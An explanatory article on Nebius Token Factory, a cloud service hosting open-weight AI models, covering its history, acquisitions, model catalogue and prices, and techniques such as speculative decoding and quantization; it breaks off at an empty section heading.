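# Nebius Token Factory, formerly Nebius AI Studio

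## What is Token Factory, and how did it grow out of AI Studio?

Nebius Token Factory is a cloud service that runs open-weight AI models and sells access to them. Its operator, Nebius, is an Amsterdam company that rents out computing power for AI. Customers pay either for the amount of text the models process or for reserved graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. The service opened in September 2024 as Nebius AI Studio and became Token Factory on 5 November 2025.

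A language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are set by training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders can only send requests to these models, which are known as closed models. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware and a licence can run the model, which is then called an open-weight model. Examples include Meta's Llama, the Chinese families DeepSeek and Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Nebius usually calls such models "open-source", a looser use of the term than programmers are used to, since developers seldom publish the training data along with the weights.

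Token Factory mainly sells inference, the work of running a trained model. This involves loading the model's weights onto GPUs, feeding it text and collecting the results.

### One request, there and back

An online shop might use Token Factory to run an assistant that answers customers' questions. When a buyer types "Where is my parcel?", the shop's program sends the question to an internet address at Nebius, along with instructions on how to answer, the name of the model to use and a secret key that identifies the shop's account. The rules for formatting such a request are called an application programming interface, or API. Token Factory follows the format of OpenAI's API, which many programs already use. When the service launched, Nebius wrote that most developers could switch to it from another provider by changing a few lines of code.

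At the other end, software checks the key and passes the request to GPUs that already hold the model. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. From these numbers, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. The software turns the numbers back into text and returns the answer, often piece by piece as it is generated, along with a count of the input and output tokens. On the pay-per-token plan, the shop pays based on that count.

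On a public endpoint, many customers use the same GPUs at the same time. A dedicated endpoint runs on GPUs reserved for one customer, who pays for the capacity and does not compete with other customers' traffic.

### Why rent a model this way?

The shop could have sent its question to a closed model instead. In the announcement of the new name, Nebius (2025) argued that reliance on closed models "can create scaling bottlenecks" and that open ones offer better economics. Nebius sells the alternative, and its argument there is thin. Roman Chernin, Nebius's co-founder and chief business officer, gave a fuller version in a 2026 interview, which Zhang Yaqi reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *“AI云新贵”Nebius CEO* (2026). Chernin conceded that the best way to build a new product today is on a frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But he said cost starts to matter once the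 product works and usage grows. By then the company knows exactly what it needs the model to do and has data from its own users. It can train an open model further on those data to get a specialised model that does the job more cheaply and perhaps better.

The move takes preparation. Chernin's example was the fintech company Revolut, which he said began with 99% of its inference budget on closed models. Before it could switch, it had to build a way to test whether a replacement model answered as well as the old one. He thinks the market badly underrates this work. The testing also has to continue, because a new open model appears every few weeks, better on some benchmarks and not on others. A host that offers dozens of models through one API makes them easier to try, but this doesn't help with tasks that only a frontier model can do.

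The shop's other option is to run an open model on its own GPUs. It would then have to choose chips, install and tune serving software, and find people who know how to do this. It would also have to pay for idle machines. Globes' *Nebius acquires 10-month old Israeli startup Inferize* (2026) explains that companies keep spare GPUs ready in case demand jumps, because a GPU cannot process requests until the model has loaded into its memory, a delay called a cold start. A host spreads the cost of idle GPUs over many customers whose busy hours differ. This advantage shrinks for a company with heavy, steady traffic, which can keep its own GPUs busy around the clock and avoid paying the host's margin.

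### The company behind it

Nebius Group is what remained of Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of Russia's best-known search engine, after it left Russia. Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. In February 2024 the company agreed to sell its Russian businesses to a consortium of Russian investors, and it completed the sale that July. It kept its young cloud business and a data centre in Finland, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nebius launches AI cloud offering with Nvidia H100s and H200s*. It took the name Nebius in August and resumed trading on Nasdaq in October. Since then it has sold computing capacity from data centres that it builds or leases and fills with Nvidia GPUs. Nebius (2024) reported revenue of $43.3 million for the third quarter of 2024, when AI Studio opened. Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026) reports $981 million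 for the same quarter of 2026, including $974 million from the AI cloud.

Token Factory is one of several ways Nebius sells that capacity. In the interview, Chernin divided the business into four layers, each with its own type of customer and unit of sale.

| Layer | What the customer gets | Who buys, by Chernin's estimate | Unit of sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hardware | Physical capacity in bulk; customers bring all their own software | Giants such as Microsoft and Meta, perhaps a few dozen worldwide | Megawatts |
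| Shared cloud | A ready-made GPU cluster with storage and networking | Hundreds to thousands of teams, mostly research-heavy | GPU hours |
| Managed inference (Token Factory) | Models that already run, behind an API | Thousands of companies that build products on top of models | Tokens |
| Agents (planned) | A finished task | Tens of thousands of developers or more | None yet |

Customers who buy at higher layers need to know less about machines, and Chernin argues that suppliers also have more room to differentiate themselves there. A customer buying megawatts brings all its own software and needs little from Nebius beyond power and chips. He named consolidation as the biggest threat to the company, because if three to five giants end up controlling everything, Nebius can serve them only at the physical layer. By that reasoning, Token Factory is partly insurance against consolidation. However,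 his customer numbers are estimates of reach rather than revenue, and Token Factory's earnings can't be worked out from the $974 million total for the whole AI cloud.

In the shop's request, the program still had to name a model. With the agent layer, a developer would hand over a task and the platform would decide how to carry it out, for example with one strong model, or with two lighter ones and a third to judge between their answers. Chernin expected this to compete directly with OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one connection. He said clearly that it was a direction and not yet a product.

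### From AI Studio to Token Factory

Nebius (2024) listed AI Studio in its news digest for September 2024, when only the inference service existed. Fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's own examples), evaluation tools and help with prompts were still planned. Users could try models side by side on a web page called the Playground without writing code. They could also choose between two flavors of a model, a fast one for uses like live chat and a cheaper base one. The largest model available was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

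Nebius advertised results "up to 4.5x faster than competitors". According to a footnote, this figure refers to the time before the first token arrives in Europe, not the speed of the rest of the answer, and is based on unnamed public benchmarks.

In October 2024, Nebius cut AI Studio's prices by up to half (Nebius, 2024). On 22 January 2025, it added the service's first models for generating images from text (SiliconANGLE, *Nebius AI Studio adds its first text-to-image models*, 2025).

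Later that month the low running costs of DeepSeek's models set off a fall in AI shares, because investors thought cheaper AI would need fewer data centres. Chernin recalled that Nebius's stock lost about 40% in a week, and that the same week brought the best sales in the company's history, because many users had found they could afford to run an open model in a real product. The sales record is his own account, but it fits the direction AI Studio took, with features suited more to people running products than to people trying out models. By the second quarter of 2025, according to Nebius (2025), the service offered fine-tuning and automatically raised its traffic limits during sudden bursts of requests.

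The renaming on 5 November 2025 made that change of audience official. AI Studio had addressed app builders and "businesses of all sizes", whereas Nebius now spoke of specialised AI companies and digital enterprises, and described Token Factory as AI Studio "redesigned for enterprise readiness". Nebius said the new features were administrative tools. Administrators could sort colleagues into teams and set what each person may do, and employees could log in with their ordinary company account through single sign-on. Token Factory also separated projects from one another, offered billing suited to larger organisations, and kept a record of activity for auditors. A bank with two hundred developers needs such controls because they cannot all share one key, whereas a start-up with two developers can do without them.

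Nebius upgraded existing AI Studio users automatically and kept the API compatible with OpenAI's format. Fine-tuning, which featured prominently in the announcement, had already been available on AI Studio for months. So the new name marked a change in the customers Nebius wanted, while the underlying technology changed less than the launch language suggests. Bloomberg Law's *Nebius Releases Platform to Run Open Models, Rivaling Microsoft* (2025) describes the launch as a bid for a larger share of the AI boom. Although the headline presents the two companies as rivals, Microsoft is also a customer for Nebius's bare hardware.

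### The deals of 2026

Bigger technical changes followed in 2026, and Nebius bought most of them from outside the company. *The AI cloud will be won at the software layer*, a Nebius post from May of that year, explains why. It divides inference into three parts: the infrastructure of data centres and networks; the model and the software that runs it; and the surrounding system that routes requests, distributes them across machines and keeps the service running. Nebius had built the infrastructure itself. For the other two parts, it wanted teams that had already spent years on the problem, because the market was moving too fast to develop all the skills in-house.

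Nebius bought Eigen AI for the model part. Nebius (2026) announced the agreement on 1 May, at a price of about $643 million in cash and shares. Nebius (2026) reported on 16 June that the deal had closed on 10 June, after regulators approved it. The company gained software that makes open models run faster on the same chips, and the people who wrote it. The Next Web's *Nebius paid $643 million for 20 people* gives the headcount as 20, or about $32 million per person. Two of the founders, Ryan Hanrui Wang and Wei-Chen Wang, came from an MIT laboratory known for work on efficient AI computing, and the third, Di Jin, had worked on Meta's Llama models. They were to open an engineering and research office for Nebius in the San Francisco Bay Area.

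The price makes more sense given the economics of selling tokens. Nebius pointed out that developers typically release open models without optimising them for production, and that most customers cannot do it themselves. If Nebius gets more tokens per second from the same GPU, it can lower its prices or keep the difference. The Next Web adds that customers in this market can easily compare prices and switch providers. A customer can join or leave Token Factory by changing a few lines of code, so greater efficiency is one of the few things that might keep it there. Nebius had some evidence of what it was buying, because the two companies had worked together before the deal and some of the models they had tuned jointly ranked among the fastest in benchmarks by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm.

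On 12 May, Nebius made a deal with Clarifai, an older AI company, without acquiring it. Paul, Weiss' *Nebius to License AI Technology, Welcome Core Team From Clarifai* (2026), a notice from Nebius's own law firm, describes a licence for Clarifai's inference and orchestration technology and the hiring of its core engineers and researchers. Orchestration means deciding which machine runs which job, and when. The parties did not disclose the financial terms. The deal was for the system part, and Nebius (2026) presented it as the complement to Eigen AI. Clarifai's software can also run on a customer's own premises, even on networks with no internet connection. Nebius said this "expands what Token Factory can become", which describes a possibility rather than a feature on sale.

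Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, became head of research at Nebius. ABI Research's *Nebius Strengthens Its Token Factory with Eigen AI and Clarifai* concluded that talent, as well as technology, drives such deals. The terms support this, since Nebius could have licensed the technology without hiring the team.

On 1 October 2026 Nebius announced that it had bought Inferize, a Tel Aviv start-up with 17 employees. Inferize specialises in shortening cold starts, the delay while a model loads onto a fresh GPU. If models load quickly enough, a host can keep fewer spare GPUs and use the others to serve paying customers. "Keeping spare GPUs running is the price of being ready for demand," Inferize's chief executive, Guy Bortnikov, told the Israeli business paper Globes. Nebius plans to build the technology into Token Factory, and the team moves with it. The company did not publish the price, according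 to Telecompaper's *Nebius acquires Israeli start-up Inferize*. Sources told Globes it was $100–130 million, while Calcalist, another Israeli business paper, reported $100–150 million. Either is a lot for a ten-month-old firm that had not yet launched a commercial product. Nebius says Inferize had a working prototype within three months of its founding, but the technology had not yet been proven under the load of a service like Token Factory.

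## Which open-weight models does it make available, and at what price?

Most of the models that Token Factory offered in late 2026 came from China. OpenRouter, the marketplace that Chernin named as a future competitor, provides one view of the catalogue because it also resells Nebius's service. It passes each developer's request to one of the hosts that run the chosen model. On 5 November 2026, its *Nebius Token Factory* page listed 21 models, 14 from five Chinese developers and seven from six American ones. None came from Europe, although Nebius is a European company.

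| Developer | Country | Models, with price in dollars per million input / output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash, two versions (0.30 / 1.20 each); V4 Pro, April version (1.75 / 3.50) and August version (1.32 / 3.96); V4 Flash (0.14 / 0.28) |
| Z.ai | China | GLM 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 (1.40 / 4.40 each); GLM 5.3 Flash (0.15 / 0.50) |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | Qwen3.8 27B (0.45 / 3.00); Qwen3 30B (0.10 / 0.30); Qwen3 Embedding 8B (0.01, input only) |
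| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.00 / 10.00) |
| MiniMax | China | M3.1 Flash (0.15 / 0.60) |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (0.30 / 0.90); Nemotron 3 Nano (0.06 / 0.24) |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open (1.25 / 4.25) |
| Reflection | US | Beam 1.0 (0.25 / 1.00) |
| Nous Research | US | Hermes 4 405B (1.00 / 3.00) |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss-120b (0.15 / 0.60) |
| Google | US | Gemma 3 27B (0.10 / 0.30) |

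A model's size is a poor guide to its price. Many of these models are mixtures of experts, which divide their weights into sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Beam 1.0 has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token. Hermes 4 405B, which Nous Research built on Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, uses all of its parameters. Although smaller, it costs four times as much as Beam 1.0 for input and three times as much for output.

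Nebius's figures for model size may be unreliable. In November its product page, *Run open models at production scale*, featured Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, and listed V4 Pro at 862 billion parameters. OpenRouter lists the same model at 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active. Compression may explain the difference, because if two four-bit weights share one byte, a program that counts bytes finds only about half the weights. The page also lists MiniMax M3 at 128 billion parameters, whereas OpenRouter lists its successor, M3.1 Flash, at 428 billion. Nebius's figure could be a misprint, but the two models need not be the same size.

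The total number of models is also uncertain. Nebius gave both "40+" and "over 60" in the press release launching Token Factory. Nebius' *Enterprise inference for open-source AI* gave "60+" in April 2026, and Chernin put the number at about 60 in the interview that Zhang reported. The November product page gives no total. Adding Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 to OpenRouter's list, which omits them, gives at least 23 models for that month. The true number is probably higher, since Nebius also sells models that generate images, priced per image, and models that rank search results, priced by input tokens alone.

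### What came and went in 2026

In January, Nebius' *Token Factory pricing* listed 30 text models. Eight of them were on the reseller Lava's list, *Nebius*, in the middle of the year. Only three were on the list of another reseller, OpenRouter, in November: gpt-oss-120b, Hermes 4 405B and one of the twelve Qwen models. Both resellers may omit models that Nebius sells directly, but the lists suggest that Nebius dropped many of the January models during the year. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was missing from Lava's list. By November, the Llama models were also missing, apart from the Llama-based Hermes, as was the only European model on the January list, Devstral Small from the French company Mistral.

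Nebius adds new models quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October and was available from Nebius through OpenRouter by 5 November. OpenRouter's *Nebius Token Factory* listed 17 models on 29 October, and over the next seven days the marketplace gained five models from Nebius and lost one. At least one of the five, V4 Pro, was not new to Nebius, since Lava had listed it months before.

Nebius withdrew a batch of models from its public endpoints on 22 June, including Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 (Nebius, 2026). According to Nebius' *Model Deprecations* (2026), the service does not redirect requests for a withdrawn model to a replacement, so a program that uses the old model's name stops working until someone changes it. Dedicated endpoints kept running, and Nebius told customers who needed a withdrawn model to ask its sales team about a dedicated endpoint. Customers who had tested a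 withdrawn model therefore have to repeat the tests on another or pay for that reserved capacity.

Nebius did not change the prices of the three models that remained available from January to November, but its newest large models cost far more than the ones they replaced. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens in January. Kimi K2.6 cost $0.95 and $4.00 by the middle of the year, and Kimi K3 cost $3 and $15 in November. Z.ai's main GLM model roughly doubled in price over the same period. The smaller "Flash" models were cheaper, but the cheapest models were no longer available. The lowest price for a text-generating model was $0.02 for input and $0.06 for output in January, and $0.06 and $0.24 on OpenRouter's November list.

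### Ways of paying

Nebius charges separately for input and output tokens on its public endpoints. Output costs more, usually two to five times as much, because the model can process the whole input in one pass but produces the output one token at a time. New customers get $1 of free credit, which would pay for more than six million input tokens on gpt-oss-120b.

The January price list still had the base and fast flavors from AI Studio. Only six of the 30 models had a price for both, and the fast flavor cost between 1.5 and 3.3 times as much as the base flavor. At least seven of the entries that Nebius withdrew in June were fast flavors. The November product page does not mention flavors and instead presents a choice between shared and dedicated capacity.

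Batch inference suits work that can wait, such as labelling a year of old support tickets. Nebius charges half the base price for it, rounded up to the nearest cent. The rounding makes little difference for large models but reduces the discount on the cheapest models. For example, an input price of $0.03 falls to $0.02, a discount of a third instead of half.

Nebius bills dedicated endpoints differently, charging for as long as at least one replica, or copy of the model, is running, even if no requests arrive. If the customer reduces the replicas to zero, both the endpoint and the billing stop, and Nebius may give the GPUs to someone else. Charges can depend on the contract, according to the billing documentation, which gives no hourly rate.

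A dedicated endpoint is cheaper than a shared one if the customer processes more than *H*/*p* million tokens an hour, where *H* is the hourly cost of the replicas in dollars and *p* is the shared endpoint's price in dollars per million tokens. For example, if the replicas cost $30 an hour and the shared endpoint costs $0.27 per million tokens, the customer would need to process more than about 111 million tokens every hour, day and night, and the replicas would have to be able to handle that many.

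### What one job costs

Suppose the online shop's assistant answers 10,000 questions. Each request contains 1,000 tokens of instructions and customer text, and each answer is 200 tokens long. That makes 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. On the base flavor of DeepSeek-R1-0528 in January, the shop would have paid $8.00 for input (10 × $0.80) and $4.80 for output (2 × $2.40), or $12.80 in total.

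Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) is the best source for current prices. It estimates each host's traffic and billings on OpenRouter and gives Nebius's prices for 27 November. The table shows those prices for the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had the most traffic of any Nebius-hosted model that day, and for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Model and terms | Input price per million | Output price per million | Cost of the job |
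|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, fast, January | $2.00 | $6.00 | $32.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, base, January | $0.80 | $2.40 | $12.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, batch, January | $0.40 | $1.20 | $6.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 5 November | $0.30 | $1.20 | $5.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 27 November, no caching | $0.18 | $0.72 | $3.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 27 November, typical caching | $0.014 | $0.72 | $1.58 |
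| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 27 November, no caching | $2.00 | $10.00 | $40.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 27 November, typical caching | $0.38 | $10.00 | $23.76 |

So the shop could do the job on a much newer model for a quarter of January's base price, or pay three times that price for the strongest model on the list.

Caching accounts for the lower figure for each model. The shop sends the same instructions with every question, so the host can store the intermediate results from processing them once and reuse them. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* puts the saving on input at up to 90%, provided the repeated text matches exactly. The saving is largest for agents, programs that call a model many times during one task and resend the whole conversation with each call. The Nebius traffic that Vantage recorded for V4.1 Flash looks like agent traffic, since 98.6% of the tokens were input and the host had already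 processed 93.6% of that input. With this mix, 10 million input tokens and the accompanying output would cost about $1.90 without a caching discount and $0.24 with one.

For much of 2026, Nebius's customers complained that they got no discount on cached prompts. In May, one user wrote on *Support Implicite/Explicite Prompt Caching*, a feature request on the company's feedback site, that GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost more at Nebius for coding agents than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Others called the missing discount a blocker for their companies, and complaints continued into September. Rivals already offered one; Fireworks AI's *Is prompt caching billed differently for serverless models?* lists a default discount of 50%. Nebius promotes open models mainly on cost, and the lack of a discount could undermine that argument for agents, one of the fastest-growing uses.

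Nebius seems to have fixed this by late November, at least for OpenRouter's customers. The indirect evidence is that the input prices Vantage calculates are far below the listed ones. Another reseller's listing, LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3*, leaves Nebius's price for cached input blank, so the discount may not apply everywhere.

### Nebius against other hosts

Any host may run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* page listed 29 hosts on 23 November. Nebius was not among them, but Vantage recorded traffic for the model through Nebius on 27 November, at 20% below the early November price. The next table compares that price with some of the others, using the September version of the model and the same job without caching.

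| Host | Input price per million | Output price per million | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morph | $0.022 | $0.40 | $1.02 |
| DeepInfra | $0.14 | $0.42 | $2.24 |
| CoreWeave | $0.13 | $0.65 | $2.60 |
| Novita | $0.195 | $0.78 | $3.51 |
| DigitalOcean | $0.225 | $0.90 | $4.05 |
| Nebius | $0.24 | $0.96 | $4.32 |
| Together | $0.30 | $1.20 | $5.40 |

At least 18 of the 29 hosts would have charged less than Nebius for the same job. Several were running temporary discounts, and the cheapest are often slow. Morph produced 69 tokens a second and Together 227. Nebius charged less for the October version than for the September one, which lowers its bill to the $3.24 in the earlier table.

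The comparison is similar for Kimi K3. Nebius charged $3 for input and $15 for output, or $60 for the job. On 25 November, OpenRouter's *Kimi K3* listed 28 offers from 19 hosts. Ten matched Nebius's price exactly, four would have cost more for this job, and 14 would have cost less, the cheapest at $21.96.

The same weights can give slightly different answers on different hosts. In OpenRouter's tests of V4.1 Flash, scores on TAU-bench, which measures how well a model uses software tools to help customers, ranged from 71.4% to 76.7% among the offers shown. Some of that spread may be chance, but hosts also run models differently. LLM Gateway lists Nebius's version of Kimi K3 as compressed to four bits per weight, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. Some developers, such as OpenAI with gpt-oss-120b, release their weights already compressed this way, so the listing alone doesn't show that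 Nebius has degraded the model.

### Does the service widen access?

Published weights are of little use to someone who cannot run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 GPUs. A host lets anyone with a few dollars use the model, which widens access to models worth having. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Nebius sells access to that model, but so do its rivals, and how much Nebius adds is harder to establish.

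Token Factory's partnership with Hugging Face, where many developers publish and download open models, might help it reach people who have never heard of Nebius. Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, said in the launch release that working with Nebius had let Hugging Face provide "faster and more reliable inference". Neither company gave figures with the statement, so it confirms that the partnership exists but gives little indication of how many people use it.

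Vantage estimates that Nebius handled between 0.0% and 0.3% of the tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace each day from 1 July to 17 November 2026. On 18 November its volume rose fivefold, from 129 billion tokens to 678 billion, and its share stayed between 1.2% and 2.4% through 27 November. Contrary Research counted more than 80 providers on OpenRouter in August, so an equal split would give each a little over 1%.

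Price is the most likely reason. On 27 November, the October version of V4.1 Flash accounted for 71% of Nebius's tokens on OpenRouter, and Nebius had cut its price by 40% sometime after 5 November. OpenRouter considers price when it chooses a host, so a cut can attract traffic without any developer making a decision, and that traffic can leave just as easily. It also brings in little money. V4.1 Flash produced 16% of that day's estimated billings of about $65,000, while Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 63% from 13% of the tokens.

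The choice of models matches what OpenRouter's users want. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that in the year from mid-2025, Chinese open models rose from about 2% of OpenRouter's usage to more than half. OpenRouter is only one route to Nebius, though, and perhaps a minor one. The technology investor Prosus said at the launch that it ran up to 200 billion tokens a day on Nebius's dedicated endpoints, which is more than Nebius handled for all of OpenRouter's users on any day from July to 17 November.

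If Token Factory closed, most users of its public endpoints could easily switch hosts, and many would pay less. Customers who need their data to stay in Europe would also have options. Opper's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists four other hosts that can keep the model's processing within the EU, and Hetzner's *AI Inference API hosted in the EU* shows that a large German hosting company now sells open-weight models by the token. The loss would be greater for customers with dedicated capacity or a model they had fine-tuned at Nebius, and perhaps for users of an ageing, expensive model such as Hermes 4 405B, which fewer hosts have reason to keep. Everyone else would lose a competitor that helps hold prices down and a backup host, which has some value. Over one day in November, OpenRouter delivered answers from V4.1 Flash 99.85% of the time by switching hosts when one failed, and estimated that the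 figure would have been 98.29% without switching.

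## How does it speed up open models and adapt them to a customer's data?

A GPU generating an answer spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory. For each token, it must read all the weights the model uses for that token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. An Nvidia H200 GPU reads about 4.8 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes at least 3.3 milliseconds. This limits a single answer to about 300 tokens a second, however quickly the chip does arithmetic. *LK Losses* (Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Nebius researchers, describes this memory bottleneck as the basic constraint on inference, one that leaves much of the chip's computing power unused.

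Token Factory gets around the limit by producing more than one token each time it reads the model's weights and by making the weights smaller.

### Speculative decoding

A model can check five tokens in roughly the time it takes to generate one, because it loads its weights only once in either case. Speculative decoding exploits this. A small draft model, typically 1–5% of the size of the target model, predicts the next few tokens. After "Your parcel", it might predict "will arrive on Monday". The target model then runs once over all the predicted tokens and computes its own probability for every possible token at each position.

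The software checks the guesses from left to right. If the draft model gave a token probability *q* and the target model gave it *p*, the software keeps the token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). For example, if the draft model gave "Monday" a probability of 0.5 and the target model gave it 0.4, the software keeps it 80% of the time. When the software rejects a token, it discards that token and every guess after it. It then draws a replacement from the tokens that the target model gave a higher probability than the draft model did, with each token's chance proportional to the difference. If the software keeps every guess, it gets one extra token from the same pass of the target model.

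The rule keeps the output statistically identical to what the target model would have produced alone. A given token is output as an accepted guess with probability min(*p*, *q*) and as a replacement with probability max(0, *p* − *q*), which add up to *p*. A bad draft model therefore reduces speed but not quality.

The method's speedup depends on how often the draft model's guesses are accepted. Suppose the draft model proposes *k* tokens and each is accepted independently with probability *a*. Each check then yields at least one token, a second with probability *a*, a third with probability *a*², and so on. The expected number of tokens per check is 1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*k*, which equals (1 − *a*^(*k*+1))/(1 − *a*). With four guesses, *a* = 0.6 gives about 2.3 tokens per check and *a* = 0.8 gives about 3.4, or 46% more. Real guesses aren't independent, and drafting takes time, so speed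 increases less than the number of tokens per check.

Nebius offers to train a draft model on a customer's own traffic, which it calls "custom speculator training". The online shop's assistant gives the same kinds of answer all day, so a draft model that has seen thousands of them should predict the next one better than a draft model trained on general text. The training requires examples of the customer's traffic, which gives Nebius a reason to store prompts.

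### Nebius's research on draft models

Developers usually train a draft model by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the target model's. The draft model is too small to match the target exactly, so the choice of measure affects which errors it makes. KL divergence heavily penalises giving too little probability to any token the target might choose, so the draft model spreads its probability too widely. The chance that the target model accepts a guessed token is the overlap between the two distributions, the sum of min(*p*, *q*) over all tokens. Samarin and colleagues train the draft model to maximise this overlap directly. In a toy example that fitted a single bell curve to a curve with several peaks, KL training produced an overlap of 50.2%, and direct training produced 60.2%.

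But training directly on overlap works poorly when the draft model starts from random weights, because its overlap with the target is so small that training gets almost no signal about how to improve. A draft model for Llama 3.1 8B trained only on overlap produced 2.81 tokens per check on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 3.75 with KL training. The paper's best method therefore combines the two. It gives KL divergence a weight of e^(−3α), where α is the current overlap, and gives the rest of the weight to overlap. The weight on KL falls from nearly 100% at the start to about 9% at an overlap of 0.8.

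The researchers tested this on six target models with 8 billion to 685 billion parameters and four draft model designs. They trained each draft model on its target model's own answers to 660,000 prompts. When the target model sampled its tokens at random, as chat services commonly do, the blended method gave 3.5–8.2% more tokens per check than KL training. For gpt-oss-120b, which Token Factory hosts, the average number of tokens per check rose from 2.46 to 2.65. When the target model always took its most probable token, the gain was only 0.5–1.8%.

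The result for DeepSeek-V3 may matter more to customers. DeepSeek released that model with a built-in draft module, which gave 3.09 tokens per check. Further training with ordinary KL divergence raised this to 4.43, and the new method raised it to 4.68, which is 5.6% higher than with KL divergence. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the module further, not from the new method. The prompts were general, so the experiment doesn't show how much a customer's own data would add.

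*SlimSpec* (Plaksin, Krutikov et al., 2026), also from Nebius, speeds up the draft model itself. The draft model's last layer scores every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, which takes 45–60% of the drafting time. Earlier methods scored only part of the vocabulary. SlimSpec still scores all of it, but first compresses the layer's input, a list of numbers, to an eighth of its length. On Llama 3.1 8B, this made the layer about five times faster, and each check yielded 99% as many tokens as before. The layer had taken up a fifth of each round of drafting and checking, so a round became 16% shorter. Producing 99% as many tokens in 84% of the time is a speed-up of about 18%, close to what the team measured.

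The table shows speed relative to the same model without speculative decoding, averaged over tests of conversation, coding and mathematics on H200 GPUs.

| Target model | Requests at once | Standard draft model | Best rival method | SlimSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1 | 1.49 | 1.81 | 1.88 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
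| Qwen3 30B | 1 | 1.91 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 30B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

SlimSpec gains between nothing and about 4% over the better of two rival methods. The paper's headline figure of "up to 8-9%" comes from comparisons with the weaker one.

The drop from one request to 64 is much larger. A GPU serving 64 requests at once reads the weights once for all of them, so it has less idle computing power, and wrong guesses use capacity that other customers need. Speculative decoding probably speeds up a lightly loaded dedicated endpoint more than a busy public one.

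Training one of these draft models took 128 to 320 GPU-hours, or 16 to 40 hours on a server with eight GPUs. A company with heavy traffic can afford that. But Plaksin and colleagues did not test target models above 50 billion parameters, long inputs or the use of software tools, which leaves out much of what Token Factory sells. Nebius has put eight draft models from the earlier paper, along with training data, on Hugging Face, so rivals can use them too.

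### Smaller weights and a stored cache

Eigen AI, the start-up that Nebius bought in 2026, specialised in shrinking models and speeding up the code that runs them. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four cuts the model to about a quarter of its size, so the GPU can read it in about a quarter of the time. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to one of them. Rounding errors matter most in weights that multiply large inputs. Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) runs sample text through the model to find these weights, then rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. Eigen AI co-founder Wei-Chen Wang won a best-paper award in 2024 for work on AWQ, which Nebius (2026) calls the standard method for running models at four bits.

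Compressing a model might make its answers worse. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests individual endpoints on tool use, difficult questions and long documents, and compares each score with that of a reference endpoint. In late November, it had these relative scores for seven Nebius endpoints, all between 98% and 102% of the reference. GLM 5.3 and Muse Spark Open, both at four bits, scored 99% and 100%. For Kimi K3 (Max), Nebius scored 100%, and providers ranged from 95% at Databricks to 101% at Parasail and Together. Compression seems to have lowered scores only slightly on these tests, though an average can hide a larger drop on one customer's task.

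The attention cache saves computation but takes up memory. To choose the next token, a model uses a mechanism called attention to compare the latest token with every earlier one. This requires two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token. A host that keeps these in memory doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 130 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills 13 gigabytes, nearly as much as the model itself. Prompt caching reuses keys and values between requests. The text has to match from the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it.

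According to SiliconANGLE's *Nebius acquires AI model optimization startup Eigen AI for $643M* (2026), Eigen AI's software improves this cache, compresses weights and replaces some of a model's kernels with faster ones. Kernels are the small programs that do the model's calculations on the GPU. Another co-founder, Ryan Hanrui Wang, is known for sparse attention, which saves work by skipping earlier tokens that hardly affect the result. Other hosts use versions of all these techniques.

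### How fast are Nebius's endpoints?

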